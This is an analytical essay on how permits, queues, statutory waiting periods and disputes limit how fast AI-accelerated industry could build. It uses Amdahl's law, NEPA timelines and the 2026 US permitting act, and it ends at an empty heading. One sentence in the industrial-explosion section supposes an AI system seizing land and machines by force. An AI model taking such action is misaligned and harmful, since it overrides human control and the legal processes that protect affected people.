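# Permits, queues and human agreement as limits on how fast things can be built

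## Why approvals and agreement remain when other work gets faster

Besides a design and a construction crew, a power plant, factory or rail line needs permits from one or more government agencies, a connection to the electricity grid, signed contracts, trained workers and sometimes the consent of a local council or its voters. Opponents can challenge many of these decisions in court. All of this takes months or years, and much of that time depends little on how fast the project can be designed or built.

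Artificial intelligence and robots could make design and construction much faster. The *schedule residue* is the part of a project's duration that would remain even then. Its size would help determine how quickly a society with very capable machines could build things.

In the United States, the rules behind much of this remaining delay have just changed. President Trump signed the 2026 permitting act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) explains that the law aims to speed up approvals for both renewable and fossil fuel projects, and that the fight over it set unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups. All existing figures on US approval times predate the signing, and there is no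 data yet on the law's effects.

### What happens while a decision is pending

In project management, *decision latency* is the time between someone receiving a request for a decision and the decision taking effect. In a short article, the consultant Henny Portman (2020) recounts that the research firm Standish Group studied decision latency for over a decade and counted it among the main reasons projects fail. The firm estimates that a project requires one decision for every $1,000 it spends on labor. The recommended remedy is to let more junior people decide and to cut steps that take time and add nothing. This works inside a company but not for a permit, because the official who decides doesn't work for the company.

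Decision latency has four parts. *Analysis time* is the time someone spends studying the request or drafting the answer. *Queue time* is the time the request waits while the staff or system that handles it is busy with others. A *fixed waiting period* is a minimum interval that the law requires even when everyone agrees. *Dispute time* is the time taken by bargaining, opposition, votes and lawsuits.

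One permit can contain all four. Suppose a company needs an operating permit for a factory under Title V of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The application lies in a pile at the state agency for three months, behind other companies' applications: queue time. An engineer there spends four months checking the emission figures and writing a draft, which is analysis time. The draft then goes to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has 45 days to review it, and after that opponents have 60 days to petition EPA to object. As the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, those 60 days start at the end of the full 45 even if EPA finishes early. A reviewer who needed one afternoon would not bring the end of the petition window forward by a day. It closes on day 105 regardless, and a lender who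 wants a permit that nobody can still challenge in this way has to sit out that fixed waiting period. If a neighborhood group files a petition on day 100 and the argument over it lasts eight months, those months are dispute time. (The 45 and 60 days are real; the other durations are made up.)

Faster thinking affects each part differently. Software that reads and drafts well can cut analysis time. It may also cut queue time, since reviewers who finish one file sooner can start the next one sooner. But day 105 is fixed until a legislature changes it, and a dispute lasts until the parties settle or someone with authority rules.

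### The arithmetic of speeding up only some of the work

The standard way to calculate the effect comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, disputed the idea that the way to make computers faster was to combine many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in real workloads were for data housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one step after another. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to do much better. Housekeeping alone would then limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of its sequential part, however many processors shared the rest. He concluded that effort on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

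The paper contains no equations. Others later put the argument into the formula that now bears Amdahl's name:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the fraction of the original duration spent on work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. The remaining fraction, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is the old total duration divided by the new one. As *s* grows without limit, the fraction of the original duration that the faster work now takes, *p*/*s*, shrinks toward zero. The overall speed-up then approaches 1/(1 − *p*), a limit that depends only on how much of the original duration went to work that did not get faster.

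A hypothetical project takes 60 months, with 12 for design, then 24 for approvals, then 24 for construction, and the steps don't overlap. Design and construction take 36 of the 60 months, so p is 0.6.

| Step | Months now | Design and construction 10 times faster | Design and construction infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Approvals | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Construction | 24 | 2.4 | 0 |
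| Total | 60 | 27.6 | 24 |

If machines do most of the work ten times faster (s = 10), the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Making the machines infinitely fast would save only another 3.6 months and raise the speed-up to its maximum of 2.5.

Approvals took up 40 percent of the original schedule and take up 87 percent of the new 27.6-month schedule. A reform that halves approval time saves 12 months in either case, which is a fifth of the original schedule but more than two fifths of the new one.

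Suppose the 24 months of approvals consist of 8 months of analysis, 6 of queueing, 4 of fixed waiting periods and 6 of dispute. If machines also did all the analysis instantly, 16 months would remain. If the queues vanished too, the remaining 10 would be statutory waits and human disagreement. These numbers are invented, and later sections use them for comparison.

The formula assumes that the job stays the same size, which favors pessimistic conclusions. In a note accompanying a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to almost nothing as a share of the whole. The same could happen with permits. If construction becomes cheap and fast, an owner may apply for a plant ten times the size, and the approvals may not take ten times as long (though a bigger plant may well attract more opponents). The wait would still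 determine when the first plant opens, but it would have much less effect on how much capacity opens on that date.

### Delays that cost nothing, until the work around them speeds up

The invented project runs strictly in sequence. Real projects overlap their steps, so a delay moves the finish date only if it lies on the *critical path*. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines this as the longest path through the sequence of activities, which determines the earliest possible completion date. Activities off that path have *float*, or slack, so they can slip by some amount before the finish date moves. A permit that takes ten months while the foundations take fourteen has up to four months of float, provided nothing needs the permit before the foundations are finished.

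TerraPower's reactor project in Wyoming illustrates this. The company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, for a construction permit in March 2024, and the formal review began that May. In June, TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts of the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The NRC completed its review in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27 and authorized the permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Full plant construction began on 23 April, the trade magazine ENR reported.

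The decision latency here, from application to authorization, was about 24 months, six more than the review itself. That figure excludes the years TerraPower spent preparing its application, which the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* mentions. But the builders had useful work to do for about 21 of those 24 months. The same article reports that a Wyoming state council approved the project in January 2025, during the federal review, so the state's decision probably added no time.

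If machines had done the early, non-nuclear work ten times faster, they would have finished it in about two months, even if it had originally filled all 21. The site would then have stood idle for the other nineteen, because the approval would have taken just as long.

In the invented project, running the 12 months of design alongside the first half of the approvals cuts the total from 60 months to 48. Once design and construction are ten times faster, the same overlap cuts it from 27.6 months to 26.4, saving about five weeks instead of a year. No amount of overlap can bring the total below the 24 months of approvals. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to watch paths that are nearly critical, since activities on them are likely to overtake the existing critical path and drive the schedule. That usually happens because something on those paths slips, but here the approvals would drive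 the schedule even if every one came on time, because design and construction had become so much faster.

Overlap has legal and practical limits too. An agency can't review a plant until some of the design is done. An owner who builds before the permit arrives may have to tear the work down, and some laws forbid building early. Under an EPA program called New Source Review, companies need an air permit before they build a major new source of pollution. As the rule stood in May 2026, they couldn't lay foundations or underground pipework for the polluting unit until they had the permit. That month EPA proposed a narrower definition of when construction begins, with data centers in mind, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) reported. Such a change would not shorten the review, but it would take part of it off the critical path. By the arithmetic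 above, that helps most while construction is still slow.

### From fast thinking to fast building

Much of the interest in these waits comes from forecasts about AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how quickly AI systems that can replace human thinking would produce factories, power plants and weapons. They expect three stages. First, AI systems direct people who do the physical work. Then robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robots and more robot factories. Finally, nanotechnology allows very small machines to assemble a wide range of structures.

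They estimate that with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labor, the number of robots could at first double in roughly a year. They guess that later doublings might take days or weeks, based partly on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. They call the work a rough research note and acknowledge its uncertainty.

Davidson and Hadshar discuss regulation only briefly. They write that AI-directed labor could in principle spread quite quickly, but that in practice the speed will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors." They add that human bottlenecks might keep the top speed below what the technology permits, but they don't quantify either effect. They examine the physical limits in more detail. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks.

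If approvals take two years, owners in an industry that doubles every year can limit the delay to construction by applying today for the factories they will need in two years. But the number of applications would then double every year as well. Unless agencies doubled their output of decisions at the same rate, time in the queue would grow without limit and become the binding constraint, even if no single review got any slower.

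Denain and Ho (2026) argue in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to build with AI's help. They focus on engineering, but approvals have been neglected in the same way. That gap is probably easier to fill, because agencies and courts keep dated records, while technologies such as self-replicating factories have not yet been built.

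Davidson and Hadshar argue that a fast industrial explosion could soon give the country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Readers often ask whether permits, queues and lawsuits would stop a superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, from gaining such a material lead so quickly.

A delay that slows every country equally does little to stop one from gaining a lead. Differences in delay between countries matter more, and their effect grows as building gets faster. For example, two countries might have the same machines and need the same 36 months for design and construction, while approvals take 24 months in one and 6 in the other. At present speeds, their projects take 60 and 42 months, so the slower country needs about 1.4 times as long. If design and construction become ten times faster, the projects take 27.6 and 9.6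 months, and the slower country needs nearly three times as long.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that faster technology is like a slowdown of everything that doesn't speed up with it, including human conversation, human learning and institutions with rigid schedules. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect an industrial explosion to shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively, if authoritarian states grow faster because they reinvest more of their output or are more willing to ignore environmental rules.

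Approval requirements also delay only those who follow them. A company that can be sued has to wait for its permit. A government that feared falling behind its rivals might suspend the rules for its own builders, and an AI system that had already seized land and machines by force would have no reason to apply for a permit.

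## Environmental review and where its years go

In the United States, complaints about slow approvals are often about environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before they make them. It applies when a project needs something from the federal government, such as a permit, a loan or the use of federal land. NEPA only prescribes a procedure, so an agency that has studied the effects properly may still approve a harmful project.

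### Three levels of review

The lightest form of review, the *categorical exclusion*, takes days or weeks and covers types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. When the effects are uncertain or probably small, the agency writes an *environmental assessment*. The longest form, the *environmental impact statement* (EIS), is for actions likely to have significant effects.

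About 99 percent of reviews use one of the two shorter forms, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. No government-wide figures exist for how long these forms take, but environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

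Energy projects follow a similar pattern. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analyzed about 32,000 energy-related reviews for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental nonprofit, and found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions. That share understates the importance of longer reviews, because many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, while large solar plants are more likely than small ones to need an environmental impact statement.

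### From notice of intent to record of decision

Suppose a company wants to build a large solar plant on federal land in the Nevada desert. It applies to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land. The company's consultants map the site and survey its plants and animals, and the agency checks whether the application is complete. This can take a year or more, and none of that time counts toward the official duration of an environmental impact statement (EIS).

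The official duration is measured from the day the agency publishes a *notice of intent* in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency then begins *scoping*, in which it asks other agencies, tribes, local governments and the public which effects and alternatives it should study. Agency staff read the replies and settle the study's outline while the company mostly waits.

Then biologists, archaeologists and engineers, many of them consultants paid by the company, finish the fieldwork and write the draft. Specialists at several agencies check the chapters, and a chapter waits whenever its specialist is busy with another project. Some delays are seasonal, because biologists have to count desert tortoises while the tortoises are active, and a team that misses the spring can lose months. If there are too many tortoises, the company may have to move its panels, and the agency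 has to wait for the company's engineers to change the design.

The agency publishes the draft and takes comments for a set period, which keeps supporters and opponents much busier than the people who wrote the draft. Staff then sort and answer the comments, revise the text and publish the final EIS. Afterward, an official signs the *record of decision*, which gives the agency's choice and the reasons for it. Under the council's long-standing rules, the official generally had to wait at least 30 days after the final EIS before signing.

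That is the traditional sequence. The council rescinded its government-wide rules in April 2025, and federal agencies have recently reduced their requirements for public and tribal input, as Zapatka and Landau note. Some future reviews will therefore have fewer steps.

### What the durations show

The Council on Environmental Quality analyzed 1,903 environmental impact statements (EISs) that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The median time from notice of intent to final EIS fell from 3.5 years for those finished in 2013 to 2016 to 3.1 years in 2017 to 2020 and 2.4 years in 2021 to 2024. For those finished in 2024 alone, it was 2.2 years.

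The final EIS completes the analysis, but the decision often takes much longer than the 30-day minimum. The median gap between the final EIS and the record of decision was 2.8 months, and the mean was 5.3 months. The council concludes that something other than its own rules delays these decisions. Faster analysis would do little to shorten this gap, since it begins after the analysis is finished.

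Zapatka and Landau found that an EIS took a median of 33 months for what they call decarbonization technologies, which include renewable and nuclear power, carbon capture and power lines. The median for solar projects alone was 21 months. *How Long Does It Take?* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, covers solar, wind and geothermal plants that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Almost two-thirds of the solar and wind projects took one to two years, but some of the others took much longer.

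The figures cited in public debate are usually larger. *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, says the review process "often takes five years or more." *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by ACEC, a trade group for engineering companies, says an EIS takes more than 4.5 years on average.

Part of the difference comes from comparing means with medians. If five reviews took 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 10 years, the median would be 2.5 years, but the slowest review would pull the mean up to 3.8. The actual median and mean for 2021 to 2024, measured to the record of decision, were also 2.5 and 3.8 years. In the council's full data, agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements within two years, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

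| Source | Reviews | Period measured | Statistic | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Environmental Quality | Finished in 2024 | Notice to final EIS | Median | 2.2 |
| Council on Environmental Quality | 2021–2024 | Notice to final EIS | Median | 2.4 |
| Council on Environmental Quality | 2021–2024 | Notice to decision | Median | 2.5 |
| Council on Environmental Quality | 2021–2024 | Notice to decision | Mean | 3.8 |
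| Council on Environmental Quality | 2010–2018 | Notice to decision | Mean | 4.5 |
| Zapatka and Landau | Decarbonization projects, mostly 2010–2025 | Start to decision | Median | 2.75 |

The engineers' figure is close to the mean for 2010 to 2018, so it is probably out of date and a poor guide to the typical case. But a developer may have good reason to say "five years." These statistics measure time from the notice of intent, and a company that spent two years on surveys and applications beforehand experienced those years as part of the approval process.

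The recent improvement may be overstated, because the council sorts statements by the year in which agencies finished them and leaves out reviews that are still under way or that agencies withdrew. If agencies finish their easy cases first, the median falls for a while even though the hard cases take as long as before. The council suggests survival analysis, a statistical method that follows all the reviews begun in a given year and accounts for the unfinished ones.

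### How much of the delay comes from review

Many supporters of reform treat NEPA as a leading cause of slow construction. A 2025 House Natural Resources Committee memo refers to "unnecessary bottlenecks" for projects subject to NEPA. Zapatka and Landau point instead to earlier research on financing, agency staffing, supply chains and local acceptance, which they consider important and overlooked. They acknowledge that their own analysis does not test whether NEPA delayed any project.

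Fraas and colleagues offer one reason to doubt that NEPA holds back renewable energy in general. Solar and wind projects that went through review made up only a small fraction of the large-scale renewable capacity that came online from 2010 through 2023, and review can't have directly delayed the plants that didn't need it.

NEPA may have influenced where developers built solar projects. About 95 percent of installed solar capacity is on private land, where a project often needs no federal decision. If developers chose private land partly to avoid NEPA, the small number of reviewed projects is partly an effect of NEPA. Tables of review times don't include developers who gave up on a good federal site and built on a worse private one, or those who gave up altogether.

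The durations also include time when nobody was working on the review. The Council on Environmental Quality could not subtract these pauses because agencies had not tracked them consistently. Work may stop because of the agency, the applicant, Congress or a public controversy, and the total duration does not show which.

Suppose an environmental impact statement for a solar plant takes 40 months. Work stops for 10 of those months because the company has lost its financing, and the company spends another 6 redesigning the plant to use cheaper panels. The statistics count all 40 months as environmental review. The company would have lost those 16 months even without NEPA, so abolishing the review would save at most 24. It would save nothing if the grid connection took the same 40 months, because the project would have to wait for the connection anyway.

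To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each pause began and ended and why it happened, when the project had funding and a settled design, and when it received each of its other approvals. They would also need to follow projects from the first application, including those that developers later moved or abandoned. The House committee's memo discusses a bill requiring annual reports on NEPA's effects on projects. Such reports would help a great deal if agencies recorded why work stopped, but more totals alone would not help much.

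On current data, NEPA seems to add little time to most energy projects but may add years to a minority of large ones. Those delays could matter a lot in a fast industrial expansion, which would involve many very large plants.

Faster design would remove some of the pauses. A company that could redesign a plant overnight would not hold up the review for six months. But the new layout may cover ground that nobody has surveyed, and the agency may have to supplement its statement. Agencies issued supplemental final statements for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024. If redesign took almost no effort, companies might do it more often, and each change could require biologists to return to the site.

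### Deadlines and the work that comes before them

In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS). An agency may extend the deadline by a specified amount. The two years begin when the agency decides that an EIS is necessary, tells an applicant for a right-of-way that the application is complete, or publishes the notice of intent, whichever happens first. The agency has considerable control over all three dates.

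This gives an agency facing a two-year limit an incentive to move work to before the clock starts. Suppose a review takes 36 months, with 6 before the clock starts and 30 after. By asking for more studies before it accepts the application, the agency could change the split to 14 and 22. The official duration would fall by 8 months, but the plant would open on the same day.

Doing more work early can save time. A company that submits complete surveys at the start spares the agency from stopping halfway to ask for them. If the company can do those surveys while it is still arranging finance, they may add nothing to the schedule. Measuring from the company's first request would show whether the whole process got shorter or work was only moved to before the clock starts, but the council doesn't measure from that point.

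Those figures don't show much effect from the deadline. The median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, two years before Congress set the deadline. It was 2.5 again in 2023 and 2.2 in 2024. Only 41 percent of the statements finished in 2024 took two years or less, but many of that year's statements had begun before the deadline existed.

The 2023 law also limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of an energy-related EIS fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed, and that 35 percent still exceeded 300. Appendices don't count toward the limit, and the study did not measure them, so some of the reduction may reflect material moved into appendices. Similarly, some of the apparent time savings may reflect work moved to the period before the notice.

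Agencies can also openly do part of a review early. In a *programmatic review*, an agency studies a whole region or type of project, and a later *tiered review* uses the results to assess a particular project. In Zapatka and Landau's small samples, the median tiered EIS took 593 days, the median standard EIS 1,087, and the median programmatic EIS 914. A developer who had to wait for both the programmatic and tiered reviews would therefore wait about 1,500 days, longer than for a standard EIS, but one who arrived after the programmatic review was finished would save about 500 days. An agency that expected machines to build very quickly could study likely sites this way before anyone applied for them.

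### What the 2026 permitting act changes

Congress returned to the subject with the 2026 permitting act. The Senate passed it on 19 November 2026, according to Johansson's *BAAJA and NEPA* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, as MPR News reported, and the president signed it two days later.

The act takes some projects out of NEPA entirely. NEPA requires review only for a "major federal action," and the act narrows that term to exclude projects with limited federal involvement. A summary by Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees gives two examples from the revised text. Federally funded broadband lines are excluded if they run through a corridor that an agency has already analyzed. Projects with Department of Transportation funding are excluded only if the federal share of the cost is less than $10 million.

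Other projects stay under NEPA but qualify for its lightest form of review. Johansson mentions certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and some small infrastructure repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, adds that agencies may combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one action. They may also skip their own review if a state, a tribe or another federal process has done an equivalent one.

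Since 91 percent of energy-related reviews were already categorical exclusions, the number of new exclusions matters less than the size of the projects they cover. Johansson also points out that an exclusion is not an approval. The Nevada company might avoid the EIS and still have to survey for tortoises, which the Endangered Species Act protects separately. Where a state's review replaces the federal one, state staff have to do the work.

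For projects that still need review, the act tightens the deadlines. The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) describes them in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a highly critical memo on the October version. Each step toward the final document and the permit has its own deadline, which the applicant can ask a court to enforce. If an agency misses one, senior career officials responsible for the review must spend at least half their working week fixing the problem. The agency head also may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the review and all outstanding permits are finished.

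These penalties would certainly get an agency's attention, but without more biologists, officials would have to take time from other projects to work on the late one. If most of the delay is time spent in the queue, a deadline for one applicant can lengthen the wait for the next. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) therefore argues that Congress must also provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity.

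An agency can also meet a deadline by studying less. Bookbinder expects this, partly because the act reduces courts' power to act on a poor review. He adds that environmental groups use the months of review to inform the public and organize opposition. A shorter review gives them less time to do so, which may help developers.

The act may leave less room for delay before the clock starts. The ENR and EPW Democrats refer to time limits for deciding whether an application is complete, so an agency could not put off that decision indefinitely. It could still call the application incomplete and ask for another survey. Agencies must also now rewrite their procedures. The bill as introduced gave them 180 days, which would end at the start of June 2027 if counted from the date of signing.

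### What AI tools can save

A large EIS seems well suited to a language model because it runs to hundreds of pages, draws heavily on earlier studies and has to answer many similar comments. The PermitAI project at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research center, has put more than 120,000 documents from about 60,000 reviews into machine-readable form. Zapatka and Landau report that the project's software labeled the documents with at least 90 percent accuracy in the laboratory's tests.

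Accurate labels make old studies easier to find, but that percentage can't be converted into months saved, and there is no good baseline for such a conversion. Zapatka and Landau had to extract dates from the documents' text because the data contained no consistent record of when each step began and ended. They argue that this lack of data has prevented anyone from working out which parts of the process cause the delays.

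The 2026 permitting act could improve environmental review. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, it provides for prototype review tools, a shared electronic permit system, and reports to Congress that compare each major agency's performance with the year before. It also lets an agency reuse analysis from a similar project, and software could help the agency find one.

How much time software could save depends on how much of a review is analysis, which nobody has measured well. A guess is that analysis takes half of the 26-month median for 2024. If software did the analysis instantly, 13 months would remain before the final EIS, plus nearly 3 more before the decision. The total would fall from about 29 months to 16, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

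Even that may be optimistic for the Nevada plant. Software could draft the chapter on tortoises in an afternoon, but the biologists would still have to wait for spring to count them. The public would still have weeks to comment, and could use the same software to send in far more comments. The agency's tools might sort those quickly, but an official would still have to decide whether to approve the plant.

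## Waiting periods fixed by law

A fixed waiting period sets a minimum time, unlike a deadline, which sets a maximum. An agency with two years to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS) may finish in six months or finish late. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes one of the first attempts to enforce the two-year limit. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a mine in Montana, sued in February 2024. That August the court called the claim premature because the agency might still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency issued the EIS in June 2025.

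Legal minimums are easier to confuse with customary delays than with queues, which have no set length and can be shortened by adding staff. Federal agencies often allow 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, but the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make rules, sets no number. The 60-day period comes from a 1993 executive order, which recommended it for most cases. A company told "we always allow 60 days" may be facing a custom that an official could decide to drop.

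### What the waits are for

Most of these periods give someone notice and time to object. Large companies that plan to merge must wait while antitrust agencies review the deal, because separating companies after they combine is difficult. People who want to sue a polluter must usually give 60 days' notice, which gives the polluter time to stop and the government time to bring its own case. Congress gets time to block an arms sale before the government signs the contract.

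Waiting periods also protect against haste and against *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. An official who wants to approve something quietly has to publish it first and give outsiders time to examine it.

The 2026 permitting act shows what can happen without such a pause. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, complained that it had received no hearing or committee report. The group's lawyers found a late amendment that appeared to set a one-year deadline for federal decisions on any project that needs neither an environmental assessment nor an EIS. They thought the deadline might apply to telecommunications licenses, workplace safety approvals and security clearances for defense facilities, but they didn't have time to determine this before the vote scheduled for 9 November. Opponents have reason to exaggerate, but a few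 more weeks would probably have been enough to establish what the deadline covered.

### Minimums in current law

| What has to wait | Minimum | Law | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new US federal rule, after publication | 30 days | Administrative Procedure Act | The agency, for good cause |
| A major US federal rule | 60 days | Congressional Review Act | The agency, for good cause |
| A large US merger, after notification | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer) | Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | The antitrust agencies |
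| A private lawsuit over water pollution, after notice | 60 days | Clean Water Act | Nobody, but some violations are exempt |
| A large US arms sale, after formal notice to Congress | 30 days (15 for NATO members and some other allies) | Arms Export Control Act | The president, by certifying an emergency |
| The close of comments on a draft EIS, for projects in the FAST-41 program | 45 days | FAST Act of 2015 | Nobody |
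| The close of comments on a developer's environmental report in the European Union | 30 days | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive | A member state, by exempting a project in exceptional cases |
| A new Swiss federal act, while citizens can demand a referendum | 100 days | Federal Constitution | Parliament, for temporary urgent acts |
| A US air permit application for a major new source of pollution | 1 year of air monitoring | Clean Air Act | The permitting authority, to no less than 4 months |

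FAST-41 is a federal program that gives large infrastructure projects a coordinated permitting timetable.

The air monitoring requirement differs from the others because the year is used to collect data. Air quality changes with the seasons, so a regulator needs measurements from all of them to know how much pollution a place already has, and better instruments can't shorten that time. But the law allows some flexibility, and regulators often accept existing data from a nearby monitor.

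Wildlife surveys can impose a similar wait. In England, developers may need to survey ponds for great crested newts, a protected species, between about mid-March and mid-June. Testing a water sample for newt DNA makes each visit much quicker, but the sample still has to be taken in the right months. A developer who needs a survey but only starts planning in July therefore has to wait until the next spring. Many developers can now skip the survey by paying into a scheme that creates ponds elsewhere.

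### What remains of NEPA's minimums

The Council on Environmental Quality's old rules set three minimum periods for an environmental impact statement (EIS). The public had at least 45 days to comment on the draft. At least 90 days had to pass between the notice of the draft and the decision, and at least 30 between the notice of the final EIS and the decision. All three minimums stopped applying government-wide on 11 April 2025, when the council's withdrawal of its rules took effect.

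NEPA itself requires much less. The statute (reproduced in Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025) requires an agency to obtain comments from other expert agencies and make its statement public, but it doesn't set a number of days for either. In 2023, Congress added a duty to ask for public comments at the start of an EIS, also without setting a number of days. The 45 days for FAST-41 projects survived the council's withdrawal because Congress had put them in a separate statute.

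Other projects follow the procedures of the agency in charge. Many agencies rewrote their procedures in July 2025, and EPA proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own in June 2026 (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

The 2026 permitting act's effect on these numbers is less clear. The version released in September would "codify public comment" in NEPA, according to Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). A minimum comment period in the statute would bind every agency. Without one, agencies could choose their own when they rewrite their procedures, which they must do by 1 June 2027, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

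Joule Post reports that only people who commented during a review's comment period can now sue over the review. An agency that cut the period to a week might also reduce the number of possible plaintiffs.

### How much of the delay the law requires

A project's *legal floor* is the shortest time it could lawfully take if all the work were instantaneous. Under the council's old rules, the floor from draft to decision was 90 days, because the comment period and the final 30-day wait both fit inside the 90-day minimum. The median EIS finished in 2021 to 2024 took 2.5 years (about 913 days) from notice to decision, so the floor was about a tenth of the total. For a FAST-41 project, the 45-day minimum that remains would be about a twentieth.

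Other laws can make the minimum wait much longer. A hypothetical gas-fired power plant on federal land needs both an EIS and a major air permit from EPA. The company monitors the air for 365 days before applying. EPA then publishes a draft permit and takes comments for at least 30 days, and the final permit normally takes effect 30 days after EPA issues it. These periods total 425 days, and the 45 days for the EIS don't add to the total because they can run at the same time.

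| Air data that the regulator accepts | Legal floor | Share of 913 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year of new monitoring | 425 days | 47% |
| Four months of new monitoring | about 180 days | 20% |
| Existing data from a nearby monitor | 60 days | 7% |

These shares are rough, since the median covers all kinds of projects and few of them need this air permit. Companies may also do much of the monitoring before the notice of intent, when the official EIS period hasn't started. The range is wide, almost entirely because of one decision by the regulator about data. The invented project in the first section falls within the range, with 4 of its 24 months of approvals, or 17 percent, spent on fixed waiting.

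If the whole process took 913 days and the law required 425 of them, then making everything else ten times faster would leave 474 days, about nine tenths of them fixed by law. An owner who expected this could start the waiting period early by putting monitors on a hundred likely sites before deciding where to build. Monitoring a hundred sites takes no longer than monitoring one, and it costs little compared with leaving a finished plant idle for a year.

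### Obeying a minimum and changing it

Persuasion can't shorten a fixed waiting period when the people involved are bound by it and can't waive it. In 1982, the Hallstroms, a couple who ran a dairy farm in Oregon, sued Tillamook County over pollution from the landfill next door. They had warned the county a year earlier but hadn't given the state and EPA 60 days' notice, as the federal waste law required. The trial judge let the case continue and found that the county had broken the law. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that the judge had no power to excuse the missing notice and had to dismiss the case.

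Many waits can be shortened by persuading an official who has the power to do so. Antitrust agencies can clear a merger before the 30 days are up. In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to complete 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, without the usual waiting period for congressional review.

The *good-cause exception* is the most widely used. An agency can skip the 30 days before a rule takes effect if it has good cause and publishes its reasons. It can also skip the earlier notice and comments if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often by claiming good cause. But courts can review that claim and tend to read the exception narrowly.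 If a company persuades an agency to use the exception on weak grounds, a court may strike down the rule and the agency may have to start again, which takes much longer than 30 days.

A government can also change the minimum itself, and how long this takes depends on where the number is written. The council's three minimums were in regulations. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the council to propose withdrawing them, and they were no longer in force by 11 April, less than three months later.

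Changing a statute usually takes longer, mostly because people have to agree first. The senators who negotiated the 2026 permitting act released it in late September, and the president signed it about two months later, 14 days after the Senate's vote. But two of the negotiators, Senators Capito and Whitehouse, were already discussing reform together on the Senate floor in July 2025, 16 months before the signing (Congressional Record, *Permitting Reform*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, they and their colleagues missed another target for a deal (E&E News, *It's official*). Gerrard (2026), in *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws*, describes the bill as the result of years of negotiations.

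Congress can act much faster when enough members agree. On 28 November 2022, President Biden asked it to impose a labor agreement to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the law four days later. The time it takes to amend a statute is therefore mostly spent on disputes, which a good enough persuader might shorten.

An amendment is rarely worth pursuing for a company that is already waiting, because even the two months from release to signature are longer than a 45-day comment period. The benefit goes to later projects. Agencies finished about 127 environmental impact statements a year from 2010 to 2024, so cutting 90 days from each would save about 31 years of project time every year, which could easily justify 16 months of negotiation.

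That figure is an upper limit. The typical decision came well after the final 30 days had run out, so removing that minimum would not have made it any earlier. Amending the legal waiting periods would matter more if agencies and builders became fast enough to be ready on the first day the law allows.

### When the constitution sets the wait

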